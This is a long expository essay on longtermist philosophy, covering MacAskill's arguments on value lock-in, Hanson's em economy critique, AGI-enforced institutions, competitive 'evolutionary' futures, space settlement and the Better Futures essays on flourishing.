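# Longtermist philosophers on value lock-in, moral pluralism and competition

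## The 2022 book: delay lock-in and keep moral views diverse

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future should be among the main moral priorities of people alive today. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a cofounder of effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others), made the case for it to general readers in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The case has three premises: future people matter morally, there could be very many of them, and people alive today can improve those future lives. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation he helped found, that if humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, about a thousand people will live in the future for each person alive today.

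One way to act on this is to make civilization last longer, chiefly by preventing extinction. Another is to make it better while it lasts. MacAskill, later with the researcher Fin Moorhouse, has written a great deal about the second, and two opposite dangers recur in that work. One is that some set of values might become permanent before anyone has found out whether it is good. The other is that competition might shape the future without anyone choosing the result. "Civilization" here includes digital minds, and MacAskill suspects that biological humans may be a very small share of all future beings. He treats a takeover by AI systems with alien goals as a change of values, since a civilization of some kind would continue afterwards.

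The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes in detail what competition might produce. MacAskill suggested the book's title, as Hanson mentions in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). "Ems" are computer emulations of particular human brains. An em thinks and behaves as the original person would, so it can do that person's job, and anyone with enough hardware can copy it. If running one em costs $10,000 a year and its work brings in $50,000, each further copy yields a profit, so employers keep making copies until competition for work pushes the wage down to little more than $10,000, the subsistence level that covers an em's hardware, power and cooling. An em that holds out for higher pay or shorter hours loses its job to a copy of someone who doesn't. In time, most ems are copies of a small number of exceptionally productive people, and the values that spread are the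 ones that help copies win work.

This outcome can arise without anyone wanting it or seizing power. An em economy is one example of a competitive descendant civilization, in which competition has determined the values of our human or artificial successors. MacAskill has never published a full assessment of one, but in his 2022 book he gives a method for judging how much such a change would matter and argues against leaving it to chance.

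### Significance, persistence, contingency

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill judges the long-term value of a change by its significance, persistence and contingency. Significance is "the average value added by bringing about a certain state of affairs". Persistence is how long that state of affairs lasts. Contingency is the extent to which it depended on a few specific actions, judged by whether and how soon it would have come about anyway.

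His example is the glyptodonts, huge armoured relatives of the armadillo that human hunters killed off about 12,000 years ago. Their extinction is as persistent as possible, because they will stay extinct until the end of the universe. Its significance includes the loss of the species itself, the shells and meat that later people went without, and the damage to ecosystems. But its contingency was probably low, because if the hunters who killed the last glyptodonts had spared them, another group would likely have killed them. The novel *Jane Eyre*, by contrast, is extremely contingent, because nobody else would have written it if Charlotte Brontë had not.

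MacAskill multiplies the three factors to get the value of a change. If a reform makes the world better by one unit a year and lasts 1,000 years, but other people would have introduced it a century later, its significance is 1 and its persistence is 1,000. Its contingency is one tenth, because without the reformers the world would have lacked the reform for only a tenth of that period. The product is 100 units, one for each year that the reform came early.

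### Why abolition might not have happened

MacAskill thinks history does not push every society towards the same values, so trying to influence a society's values can be worthwhile. His most detailed case study is the abolition of slavery.

MacAskill rejects the common view that slavery ended because industrialisation had made it unprofitable, an explanation that goes back to Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He relies above all on Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977), which turned most historians against that explanation. He also points to the Netherlands, which was in some ways the first modern economy and where the Industrial Revolution could easily have begun. Dutch campaigners collected almost no signatures for their petitions against slavery.

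According to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, much of the research behind MacAskill's account came from the historian Christopher Leslie Brown. Brown has called the British antislavery movement "a contingent event that just as easily might never have occurred". In the late 1780s, a small group committed itself to ending the British slave trade. According to Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the American Revolution and its aftermath created the circumstances for this. Defeat had made Britons unusually willing to hear proposals for the moral reform of their empire. Some who took up the cause also had other aims. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) mentions Evangelicals who hoped to make piety fashionable and Quakers who wanted a firmer identity for their denomination.

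MacAskill takes seriously the rival view of the historian David Eltis, who holds that the general spread of liberal thought in northwestern Europe made abolition very likely, because people who believe in equal rights come under pressure to be consistent. MacAskill answers that societies tolerate inconsistency for very long periods. For example, most countries allow alcohol and tobacco but punish the use of other drugs, and cruelty to a dog causes public outrage while billions of farm animals suffer. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he suggested even odds that a society with today's technology would have banned slavery, and did not rule out lower odds.

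Even a generous estimate of the abolitionists' effect falls well short of the book's million-year horizon. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, finds it hard to believe that abolition would never have come, since in other rights movements many people seem to have reached the same ideas at about the same time. Plant supposes that the early abolitionists brought the end of slavery forward by 300 years, which by MacAskill's formula gives a contingency of 0.03 percent over a million years. The journalist Kelsey Piper similarly argues, in *What We Owe The Future*, that abolition was an astonishing humanitarian triumph that justifies itself mostly through what it did for enslaved people, their children and their grandchildren.

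The arithmetic is right. History can show that a society may keep terrible values for centuries with nothing to correct them, but MacAskill also needs something that would make those values permanent. He asked Wiblin to imagine second-century Rome, where people were enslaved and killed for entertainment, on the point of building some incredibly powerful technology. A 300-year delay in moral progress matters enormously if the values of the day become permanent during that time.

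### Molten glass and what would set it

MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes while it is hot but which is very hard to reshape once it cools. His example is ancient China during the Hundred Schools of Thought period, when Confucians, Legalists, Daoists and Mohists competed for influence. Confucianism won under the Han dynasty. By the Song dynasty, about a thousand years later, ideological change was still possible but far more difficult. MacAskill thinks the whole world is now in a period like that of the Hundred Schools, and that new technology could end it.

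The end result would be value lock-in. The definition that appears in Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* describes this as an event that causes one value system, or one set of them, "to persist for an extremely long time". Afterwards, the values of those with power fall within a much narrower range than before and are very unlikely to move outside it. MacAskill describes two main ways this could happen.

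In the first case, somebody uses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as people can and do them at least as well, to lock in their values. Until now every ruler has died, and successors have drifted from the founder's aims or lost to rivals. An AGI need not die, because software can copy itself exactly, keep back-ups and move to new machines as the old ones wear out. So a ruler could build AGI agents that share the ruler's goals, or write a fixed description of the desired future into a system that pursues it. Rulers could also upload themselves, using emulation to stay in power, whereas Hanson's ems are a workforce. If such a ruler, company or state also came to dominate the world, no competing value system would remain to dislodge it. MacAskill says that writing let ideas influence societies for thousands of years, and that AI could extend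 their influence to millions.

The second route is competition between cultures, which needs no such ruler. Cultures vary, some do better than others in a given environment, and people pass on the attitudes of the successful ones. MacAskill writes that a culture can gain ground by conquering others, attracting immigrants, coping better with a new environment, or having more children. A culture that gets ahead then tends to entrench itself. If one culture spreads everywhere, the competition that used to change values ends, and that culture's values may last as long as any dictator's.

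MacAskill argues that cultural success is a poor guide to moral quality, because several sets of attitudes can be equally stable and spread equally well even though some are morally far better than others. People who think eating meat is wrong, for example, have reason to be very glad that Hindu and Buddhist cultures came to treat vegetarianism as a mark of integrity, since cultural fitness did not require it.

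An em economy would follow the second route, probably much faster than human societies would. Among humans, differences in birth rates take generations to shift the balance between cultures, but ems could multiply as quickly as factories could build computers. MacAskill does not draw this conclusion in 2022, though it follows from his own list. Whether the competition would ever settle down is a separate question, and Hanson complains that MacAskill conflates two quite different processes, a takeover and an evolutionary contest.

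### Is the glass really molten now?

In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) doubts the whole pattern of early plasticity and later rigidity. He complains that MacAskill never offers a measure of how plastic a society is, and that MacAskill elsewhere describes the present as an age of homogeneity with a single global culture, which hardly resembles China's Hundred Schools period. That period is also known as the Warring States, and Schliesser suspects that the absence of an empire kept its many schools alive. If so, anyone who wants diversity should study the institutions that prevent empires, a subject to which he thinks MacAskill gives almost no weight. Technology doesn't always make values more alike either, since the invention of writing led to an explosion of cultural variety. And a paper that MacAskill cites for the power of AGI to fix values assumes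 that most of the world's economic and military powers first agree to set up an institution to do it, which Schliesser calls a utopian thought.

MacAskill can give up much of the history and still answer this. He would still have the argument, as Piper states it, that if people build superintelligent machines that steer civilization by their builders' values, whatever changes values today has an outsized effect later. That argument requires only that people can still change their values now and may soon be unable to, not that the present is especially diverse. Homogeneity would then be a sign that values are already becoming fixed, which makes the matter more urgent. Lock-in also doesn't depend on the great powers agreeing, because MacAskill thinks conquest may well be the most likely way for one value system to become dominant.

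This is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend almost entirely on a forecast about AI rather than on the historical record. Piper says that without lock-in there is little longtermist case for trying to change people's values. She also expects a different failure, in which developers do not manage to give their systems the intended goals. MacAskill put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at only about 3 percent in the book, so he worried more than most of his colleagues about AI that faithfully carries out bad human values. The reply also leaves Schliesser's point about institutions unanswered, because a forecast of lock-in is a reason to protect diversity but not an account of what protects it.

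### Moral exploration and its limits

In the meantime, MacAskill wants a morally exploratory world, one that keeps many moral views alive and open to argument so that society can go on improving its values. If lock-in is coming regardless, he would rather see open-minded values locked in than parochial ones. But "transparently removing the risk of value lock-in altogether is even better", he writes in a passage that Schliesser (2023) discusses at length in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*. Transparency matters because if everyone can see that no group will get to fix its values for good, no group has a reason to race for the chance, and groups are less tempted to cut corners on AI safety or start a war.

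MacAskill's practical proposals are fairly liberal. He wants governments to avoid even small-scale lock-ins and to allow more political experiments, for example in charter cities, which would run under their own laws. He wants free speech, so that better ideas can spread, and fairly free migration, so that people can leave bad societies for better ones. He also suggests international norms or laws to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. Some of these measures work against each other. MacAskill himself lists immigration among the ways a culture becomes powerful, so free movement could concentrate people in one or two very attractive societies. The limit on population would then have to restrain the same societies that his migration policy had helped to grow.

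Schliesser also argues that real moral pluralism means tolerating closed-minded and morally cautious views, including those of people who will never agree and do not want to explore. In his view, MacAskill has no political theory for tolerating such people, because he defends a plurality of values as a way for everyone to learn. The criticism is fair of the 2022 book. A devout community that regards its moral questions as settled adds to the world's diversity but has no interest in learning from it.

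MacAskill proposes as an ideal a long reflection, a stable world, safe from catastrophe, in which people work out what a flourishing society would be before they do anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems or locking in values. He thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this. In the interview he added that it might take far less time, perhaps a decade, if AI speeds up ethical thinking as it speeds up technology. For that reason he wants AI that reasons well and answers questions to arrive before AI that pursues its own goals. The historical precedents are discouraging, since MacAskill could not name a ruler who, after gaining power, had hired advisers, including moral philosophers, to try to change the ruler's own ideology.

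A world that spends centuries exploring moral views needs protection from people who would rather stop exploring. MacAskill argues that people therefore have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the lock-in paradox. Many constitutions already do this by forbidding a majority to abolish elections. Each protected institution carries a small risk that today's judgement is wrong, but MacAskill accepts that risk because he thinks the alternative is worse.

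The alternative is laissez-faire, in which cultures compete without any protection. MacAskill objects that this competition rewards the wrong qualities. A society may have more children than its neighbours, or a faster-growing economy, without having better values. Military strength is an even worse test, because an ideology that produces great armies and wants to eliminate its rivals can suppress all the others, whatever their merits. He thinks moral views improve mainly through reason, reflection and empathy, and through persuading other people by those means. Competition between ideas in a free debate can help with that, and so can competition between cities for residents who are free to leave.

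The same reasoning applies to ems, although MacAskill does not say so. If a billion copies of one diligent worker crowd out everybody else, we can infer that this worker was cheap to run and good at the job, but not that its outlook deserves to fill the future. To keep other outlooks alive, somebody would have to limit copying or reserve resources for ems who lose the competition for work. They would have to enforce the rule everywhere, since an exempt territory could soon outgrow the rest. An authority strong enough to do that might also be able to impose its own values permanently, which is why Hanson considers MacAskill's remedy more dangerous than the competition it would restrain.

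## The dispute of 2022 to 2026: will competition between values end?

Hanson's fear of an authority strong enough to restrain competition is part of a larger disagreement about whether competition between values will ever end. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he objects that MacAskill's 2022 book confuses a takeover, in which one immortal power imposes its values, with an evolutionary contest, in which nobody is in charge. Hanson thinks MacAskill's most dramatic claims, that this century may settle everything after it, depend on a takeover. He also thinks immortality would contribute much less to a takeover than MacAskill supposes.

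Hanson argues that immortality gives no one control and doesn't keep values stable. Until recently biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete all the time. Cities, clubs, firms and nations can outlive their members while their aims change greatly. Software never dies of old age, but its values often change and it steadily decays. To take over, a power must already have stable values and outpace everyone else. Hanson thinks the only scenario in the book that could produce such a power is "foom", in which a single AI quickly develops abilities far beyond those of all humanity combined. He has argued for years that foom is unlikely. Even that AI would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so its values would not last forever.

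Hanson guesses that values will converge much faster if people empower central organisations, or global mobs, to regulate competition than if they leave it alone. He suspects that many supporters of such regulation believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose a fair contest. He doesn't accuse MacAskill of this, but says that MacAskill never considers how his remedy could cause the lock-in he wants to avoid. Hanson also doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far, so he sees little benefit to offset the risk.

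### How an institution could keep the same values

Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give the fullest account of how values could stay fixed in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works. They define global value lock-in as a situation in which the values of all powerful actors have narrowed to a much smaller set and are very unlikely to leave it. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in as a state in which key features of civilization are "almost impossible to change". Ord's definition fits badly when a ruler could change course at any time but never wants to, because change is then possible but very unlikely.

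Under the newer definition, lock-in has to last millions of years, though not forever, and make a real difference to the value of the future. Values that hold until aliens arrive in a billion years would qualify, so Hanson's point about aliens is not an objection to lock-in so defined. Lock-in also doesn't require a plan, so an evolutionary contest could produce it.

MacAskill later condensed the mechanism into four steps:

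1. Build an AGI that understands a constitution and has the enforcement of that constitution as its goal.
2. Give it the power to enforce the constitution. It could run the country itself, or engineers could design all military and police robots to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building disloyal ones.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster destroys them all.
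4. As later systems learn and change, restart the original and have it check that they still hold the original goal.

He compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to rule on the US Constitution.

Reliable storage is the easy part, because the chance that random damage corrupts most copies of the data falls exponentially with the number of copies. Engineers can protect a calculation in a similar way, by running each part on several machines and keeping the most common answer. A calculation of *w* operations then takes on the order of *w* log *w* operations, which is manageable even when *w* is enormous.

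Learning is harder to control, because a system's goals might shift even when every calculation runs correctly. Human values seem to consist of many scattered intuitions and habits of thought, and if an AGI's values are like that, new experience could alter them. For an important decision, an institution could start several fresh copies of the original AGI, brief each one differently, and have them discuss the answer. It could also reset its working systems often and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. If some argument kept turning loyal systems into doubters, the institution could refuse to consider it. At the extreme, it could stop philosophical or even technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a civilization could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because a stagnant one could do so. Aliens aside, they think it more likely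 than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years.

This is a good answer to Hanson's examples of drift. A firm's aims change partly because new people take over, and nobody can bring the founder back to object. The answer also doesn't depend on foom, since AI of roughly human ability would be enough. But Hanson is right that immortality alone achieves little. Finnveden and colleagues cite a supporting calculation by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer if nobody aged.

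They leave open how anyone would come to dominate. They argue that lasting institutions are feasible, without saying how likely they are, and they assume either an institution with no serious economic or military rival or an agreement among most of the world's powers. Schliesser called this assumption utopian. One of their historical cases shows why they need it. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A country that freezes its values while its rivals remain free to change could face the same pressure.

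They also give Hanson some support on central powers. They write that making a society stable against everything except democratic voting or moral reflection might require some of the same procedures as locking in particular values. If so, MacAskill's protected period of exploration would need many of the procedures that a dictator would want.

Competition between values might end without a dominant institution if technology stopped changing, people no longer died of old age, and AGI could serve any goal equally well and at the same cost. A monastery and an arms company could then use equally capable machines, so their beliefs would make much less difference to which of them prospered. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that values might stabilise by default in those conditions. But they might not if groups still differ in how much they save, because a group that spends its wealth on living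 well has less left for expansion than one that reinvests everything, even if their machines are equally good.

### Futures that nobody chooses

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines this sort of competition. Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors pushes the world "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". Such a future need not be bad. Not all competition counts, since a society may set up markets and elections on purpose, and a compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied is still a choice.

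His historical case is the rise of agriculture. Farming yielded more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than the people they displaced. Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, since nobody had chosen it.

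Today competition seems gentler. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules would probably help their economies. Assadi gives two reasons to expect competition to intensify. First, if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then push people back to subsistence. Second, technology now changes too quickly for any set of institutions to stay advantageous long enough to spread everywhere. If technological change slows, the most advantageous institutions will have time to spread.

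Finnveden and colleagues, by contrast, expect societies to become more stable when technology stops changing. The two claims are compatible, because a power that already dominates is safer once no invention can upset its position, but among rivals of similar strength, even small advantages then have time to add up. The outcome depends heavily on whether anything has restrained competition before then.

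Assadi names three conditions, any of which could end competition between values. The most obvious is a world government, which could ban practices that help whoever adopts them but that almost nobody wants everyone to adopt. States might create one voluntarily, or one state might conquer the others. The industrial revolution raised Britain from about 1 percent of world output to about 15 percent, and a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 percent to perhaps 95. A world government would also have to last, because even one that broke up after a million years would have ruled for a tiny fraction of the time that the Earth can still support life.

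Strong multilateral coordination could have the same effect without a central ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by limiting licences, dividing the water into numbered spots, drawing lots for them and moving along one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves. States find this harder because they hide information from each other and cannot make binding promises. Some writers expect AGIs to solve both problems by showing each other their code, but Assadi replies that a large neural network may find its own "code" as hard to read as we find our brains. Technology can also help deceivers. A 2015 programming contest asked for innocent-looking software to inspect nuclear warheads that a treaty partner was dismantling. The winning program could pass off an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead.

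The remaining condition is a strong defensive advantage, which lets people ignore their competitors and survive. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands had this advantage as long as farmers lacked the ships to reach them.

Assadi turns this into a lower bound, assuming that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions fail:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

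He supplies no numbers. If someone gives each condition a 60 percent chance of holding when the earlier ones have failed, the bound is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent. At 50 percent each, it is 12.5 percent. Both figures assume that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems, and they would be lower if they included the chance that it doesn't. To dismiss an evolutionary future altogether, a person has to be very confident that at least one of the three conditions will hold.

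Yet Assadi is wary of trying to bring them about. He agrees with Hanson that a world government could become a tyranny, and quotes Bryan Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian state would be unusually durable, because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone and its officials would see no better society elsewhere. He thinks coordination between states may be a more promising goal. But the more competition has driven history, the less reason people have to think that their own good decisions could stop it.

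### Persistent path-dependence

MacAskill returned to the question in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which treats lock-in as a strong form of persistent path-dependence. An effect is persistently path-dependent if it could easily have gone otherwise, is expected to last for a meaningful share of civilization's lifetime, and predictably changes the expected value of the future. He is responding to the view that, apart from extinction, the effects of anything done today will wash out over time. He argues that although history has been in constant flux, it could still settle, as a roulette ball does after the wheel has been spun.

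One of his mechanisms is the design of successors. Most new beings will probably be AI systems, whose preferences their makers can choose, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's. If engineers designed every citizen to approve of the regime, a dictator would not need secret police. Freer societies could also lose a source of moral progress. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die, and MacAskill thinks moral progress might work the same way. Generational turnover would no longer produce that progress if each generation designed the next to share its moral views.

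People may also learn to edit their own minds. A religious zealot could choose to be certain of their beliefs whatever the evidence, and other people might face social pressure to make the approved attitudes of the day permanent in themselves. Some edits would leave a person unwilling to undo them, such as a wish to obey a certain teacher together with a wish to keep that wish. MacAskill worries about this mainly when the people editing themselves will hold power for an extremely long time.

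Neither technology protects values from competition. If one company designs its digital workers to keep an old creed and another designs them purely for output, the second will probably outcompete the first. Design could even speed up selection, because employers could make a more competitive mind directly instead of waiting for one to appear. A reader commenting on *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's short summary of the essay, similarly asked whether natural selection would continue among undying institutions with conflicting values.

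One of two possible answers in MacAskill's essay is that power becomes so concentrated that the institutions have no serious rivals. He thinks this is fairly likely after an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and a small lead grows into a decisive one. The future would not be settled at once, because a dictator might still reflect or give up power. But a dictator would never have to hear an opposing view, and MacAskill thinks people who seize such power are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic.

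Rulers could gain permanent control in stages. In MacAskill's example, the leaders of a one-world government make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to develop the means to secure another 20 years, and then use those 20 years to develop the means to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control. The example begins with a world government already in place, so it doesn't answer Hanson's doubts about how one power would come to rule. But it describes well how a global authority created to restrain competition could become permanent, which is the outcome Hanson fears.

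MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. A fall of a third would reduce the standard deviation, a more intuitive measure of the spread, by only about 18 percent. The estimate is his personal judgement, and he doesn't derive it. It is more modest than the book's claim, quoted by Hanson, that this century might well determine how the whole future goes.

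His forecasts of when this might happen are already dated. In 2025 he put the chance of an intelligence explosion beginning within ten years at over one in three. By November 2026 his colleague Tom Davidson was writing in Forethought's newsletter about recent shifts towards earlier forecasts. MacAskill's broader view has not changed. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), written with Assadi, he argues that many interventions could substantially influence the long-term future in ways other than preventing existential catastrophe.

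### Would the first to reach the stars keep them?

In MacAskill's other answer, no power has to dominate. Under defense-dominance, holding territory is much easier than conquering it, so even weak groups can keep what they have. This is Assadi's defensive advantage. On Earth it has always been temporary, because attackers eventually found ways past castles and trenches, but MacAskill thinks it might last indefinitely between star systems. If it does, the first distribution of star systems could shape everything afterwards, even though owners could trade systems or give them away. A rule of finders keepers would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Settlement could also begin surprisingly early, because sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies too,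 would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

Whether one power could claim all of this depends partly on whether it could keep its rivals on the ground. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) estimate in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* that occupying the best orbits and lunar sites would add only about $49–73 billion to a rival's costs, or 5–7 percent of a trillion-dollar space programme. Force would be more effective. A system of satellites that shot down rockets as they launched from today's fixed sites would cost about $150–390 billion to set up, and $0.6–1.6 trillion over twenty years. The United States could afford it, and is already pursuing a missile defence system with similar capabilities.

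Rivals could launch more rockets than the satellites could stop, destroy the satellites, or threaten war on Earth. Stone and colleagues see about an 85 percent chance that growth in space gives the first mover a large lead that a well-resourced rival could still recover from. They give about 5 percent to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning complete domination without effective opposition, and the remaining 10 percent to power in space reflecting power on Earth. According to the notes for *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), a Forethought podcast, Parrack also expects the United States to build the capability but not use it.

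These estimates make it unlikely that the first country into space could keep everyone else out and impose its values throughout space. They don't refute MacAskill's argument, because several powers could each claim star systems and keep them. But Stone and colleagues study launches from Earth, so their estimates don't show whether anyone could defend a distant star system. If attackers had the advantage there, several powers in space would keep competing on a much larger scale.

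Even perfect defences would protect only what a group already held, and groups would first have to race to claim it. A Forethought newsletter article describes a free-for-all in which settlers might waste huge amounts of energy to make their probes slightly faster, which Hanson called "burning the cosmic commons" in 1998. The race could favour "locust" values, whose holders want only to acquire and consume resources. Assadi mentions that groups with other aims could avoid this outcome by competing just as hard at first and pursuing those aims once they were safe. They would have to give up present consumption for benefits far in the future, and still have the same aims when the race was over. If they failed, groups with locust values would control the stars, and defense-dominance would let them keep that control.

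## The August 2025 essays: convergence and compromise

A civilization with locust values would survive, perhaps for billions of years, but waste nearly everything it owned. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, an essay series partly co-written with Moorhouse, argues that losses of this kind deserve about as much attention as extinction. He describes the future's prospects with two numbers, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the chance of avoiding extinction or any other near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if civilization avoids such a loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. Forethought's *Supplement* to the series multiplies the two to approximate the future's overall expected value.

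If Surviving is 80 percent and Flourishing is 10 percent, which is close to MacAskill's own views, their product is 8 percent. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 percent, a gain of 2 percent of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as possible, given survival, would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 percent, which is 36 times as large. Raising Flourishing from 10 to just 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

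The ratio depends heavily on the inputs. It is 361 with inputs of 95 and 5 percent, and almost 10,000 with 99 and 1 percent. It also measures the value of a complete solution, not whether anyone could achieve one. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his position, so he claims only that the two kinds of work have similar priority.

A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* doubts that humanity would survive without also flourishing. The commenter argues that if people solve AI alignment, near-optimal flourishing will probably follow, and if they don't, everyone will die. To answer this, MacAskill and Moorhouse have to show that a very good future is hard to reach by accident and that the people in charge probably wouldn't reach it on purpose.

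### A narrow target

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90 percent of that value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50 percent. They measure value by comparing futures with gambles. A future has 10 percent of the best feasible value if it is as good as a 10 percent chance of the best future and a 90 percent chance of extinction. So anyone who prefers a guaranteed pleasant future to a coin toss between the best future and extinction counts the pleasant one as mostly great.

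The essays' test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war, a restored Earth and very little suffering among animals or digital minds. This future might lose most of the possible value in ways its inhabitants never notice, even though many people would think it about as good as a future could be. It may be far too small. Its citizens may own digital minds that could have had much better lives, or they may give those minds the vote and hand control to a faster-growing population with different values. A world of knowledge and achievement may waste resources that could have produced bliss if conscious experience is all that matters, but a world of pure bliss may be nearly worthless if knowledge and friendship matter too.

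Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, in which case one very low score would remove most of the value. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors would have an average of 0.78 but a product of only 0.021. If there are five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected product is about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48.

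This result relies on the factors being independent. A society that is good at finding its mistakes might do well on all of them. Moorhouse accepts in Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) that if the factors are correlated enough, most civilizations that survive will flourish.

The size of the target also depends on whether value has an upper limit. Under total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, value has no upper limit and is roughly linear in resources at large scales. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect the best use of matter and energy to produce far more value than almost any other use, so achieving most of the possible value would require settling most of the galaxies and devoting them to almost exactly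 that use.

A bounded view, which sets a limit on value, looks more forgiving because a civilization might approach the limit despite many mistakes. But if the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains vast numbers of alien civilizations, humanity can add only a tiny amount to the total value. Over such a small range, a curve that eventually flattens is almost a straight line, so the view is linear in practice.

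The limit might instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. Suppose that goods and bads have separate limits of equal size, and that one star system of happy people gets more than halfway to the limit on goods. One star system of misery then gets more than halfway to the limit on bads, so a civilization spread over 10²² stars would fall short of a mostly-great future if just one of its star systems were miserable. A less strict version subtracts the bads from the goods before applying the limit. But if a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel out some number of happy galaxies, this version oddly implies that adding a single happy star system turns a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one.

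These arguments apply only to moral views that can give every future a number. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most people today probably don't hold such a view, and they leave the alternatives for other work. So they have shown that the target is narrow for most theories of the kind they study, but not for most people. Moorhouse also warns, in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value need not be barren. It might be our own world with all its harm and pain removed.

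### Would most people come to agree?

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Aeroplanes are common, even though very few arrangements of metal can fly, because engineers set out to build them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. They call this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, or WAM-convergence. It requires people to want whatever is best, even if that turns out to be something they don't yet care about. Someone who would keep trying to help the poor even after learning that something else mattered more doesn't qualify. If WAM-convergence were likely, even a global dictatorship might turn out well, because the dictator would work out what was best and do it. A surprising number of the essay's draft readers believed this.

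People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once people can pursue their final aims directly. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences would both build hospitals today. With enough technology, the first might create undifferentiated bliss containing hardly any preferences, which the second would consider a poor life. Some present agreement also comes from outside pressure. In 1890, while the US government was pressing the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the Church's president received a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

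Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start in the same place and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but they may be far apart after 100 miles.

That comparison assumes that reflection doesn't move people towards the same views. A defender of convergence can reply that much moral disagreement is about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Superintelligent advisers could settle many such questions and point out plain errors of reasoning, so good arguments might move everyone towards the same views. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that AI will make much better reflection possible, but doubt that people will want to act on the results. Politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than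 whether it is wrong.

Past moral progress is only limited reassurance, because much of it came from wronged groups speaking up for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain.

The rest of the case depends on whether moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If it is, everyone has something to converge on, but the correct view may strike most people as alien. On one theory of moral judgement, believing that an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. People might then prefer not to learn moral facts that would make them act against their own interests. On the rival theory, a person can believe that an act is wrong and not care, so a whole society could know the truth and not act on it, just as many people already think they ought to give more to charity but don't.

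Human psychology is another reason for doubt. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) argue that people will remain partial to themselves and those close to them unless somebody enhances their moral motivation, perhaps by biological means. Without such enhancement, they think, concern for the distant future is unlikely to become a leading ideal worldwide.

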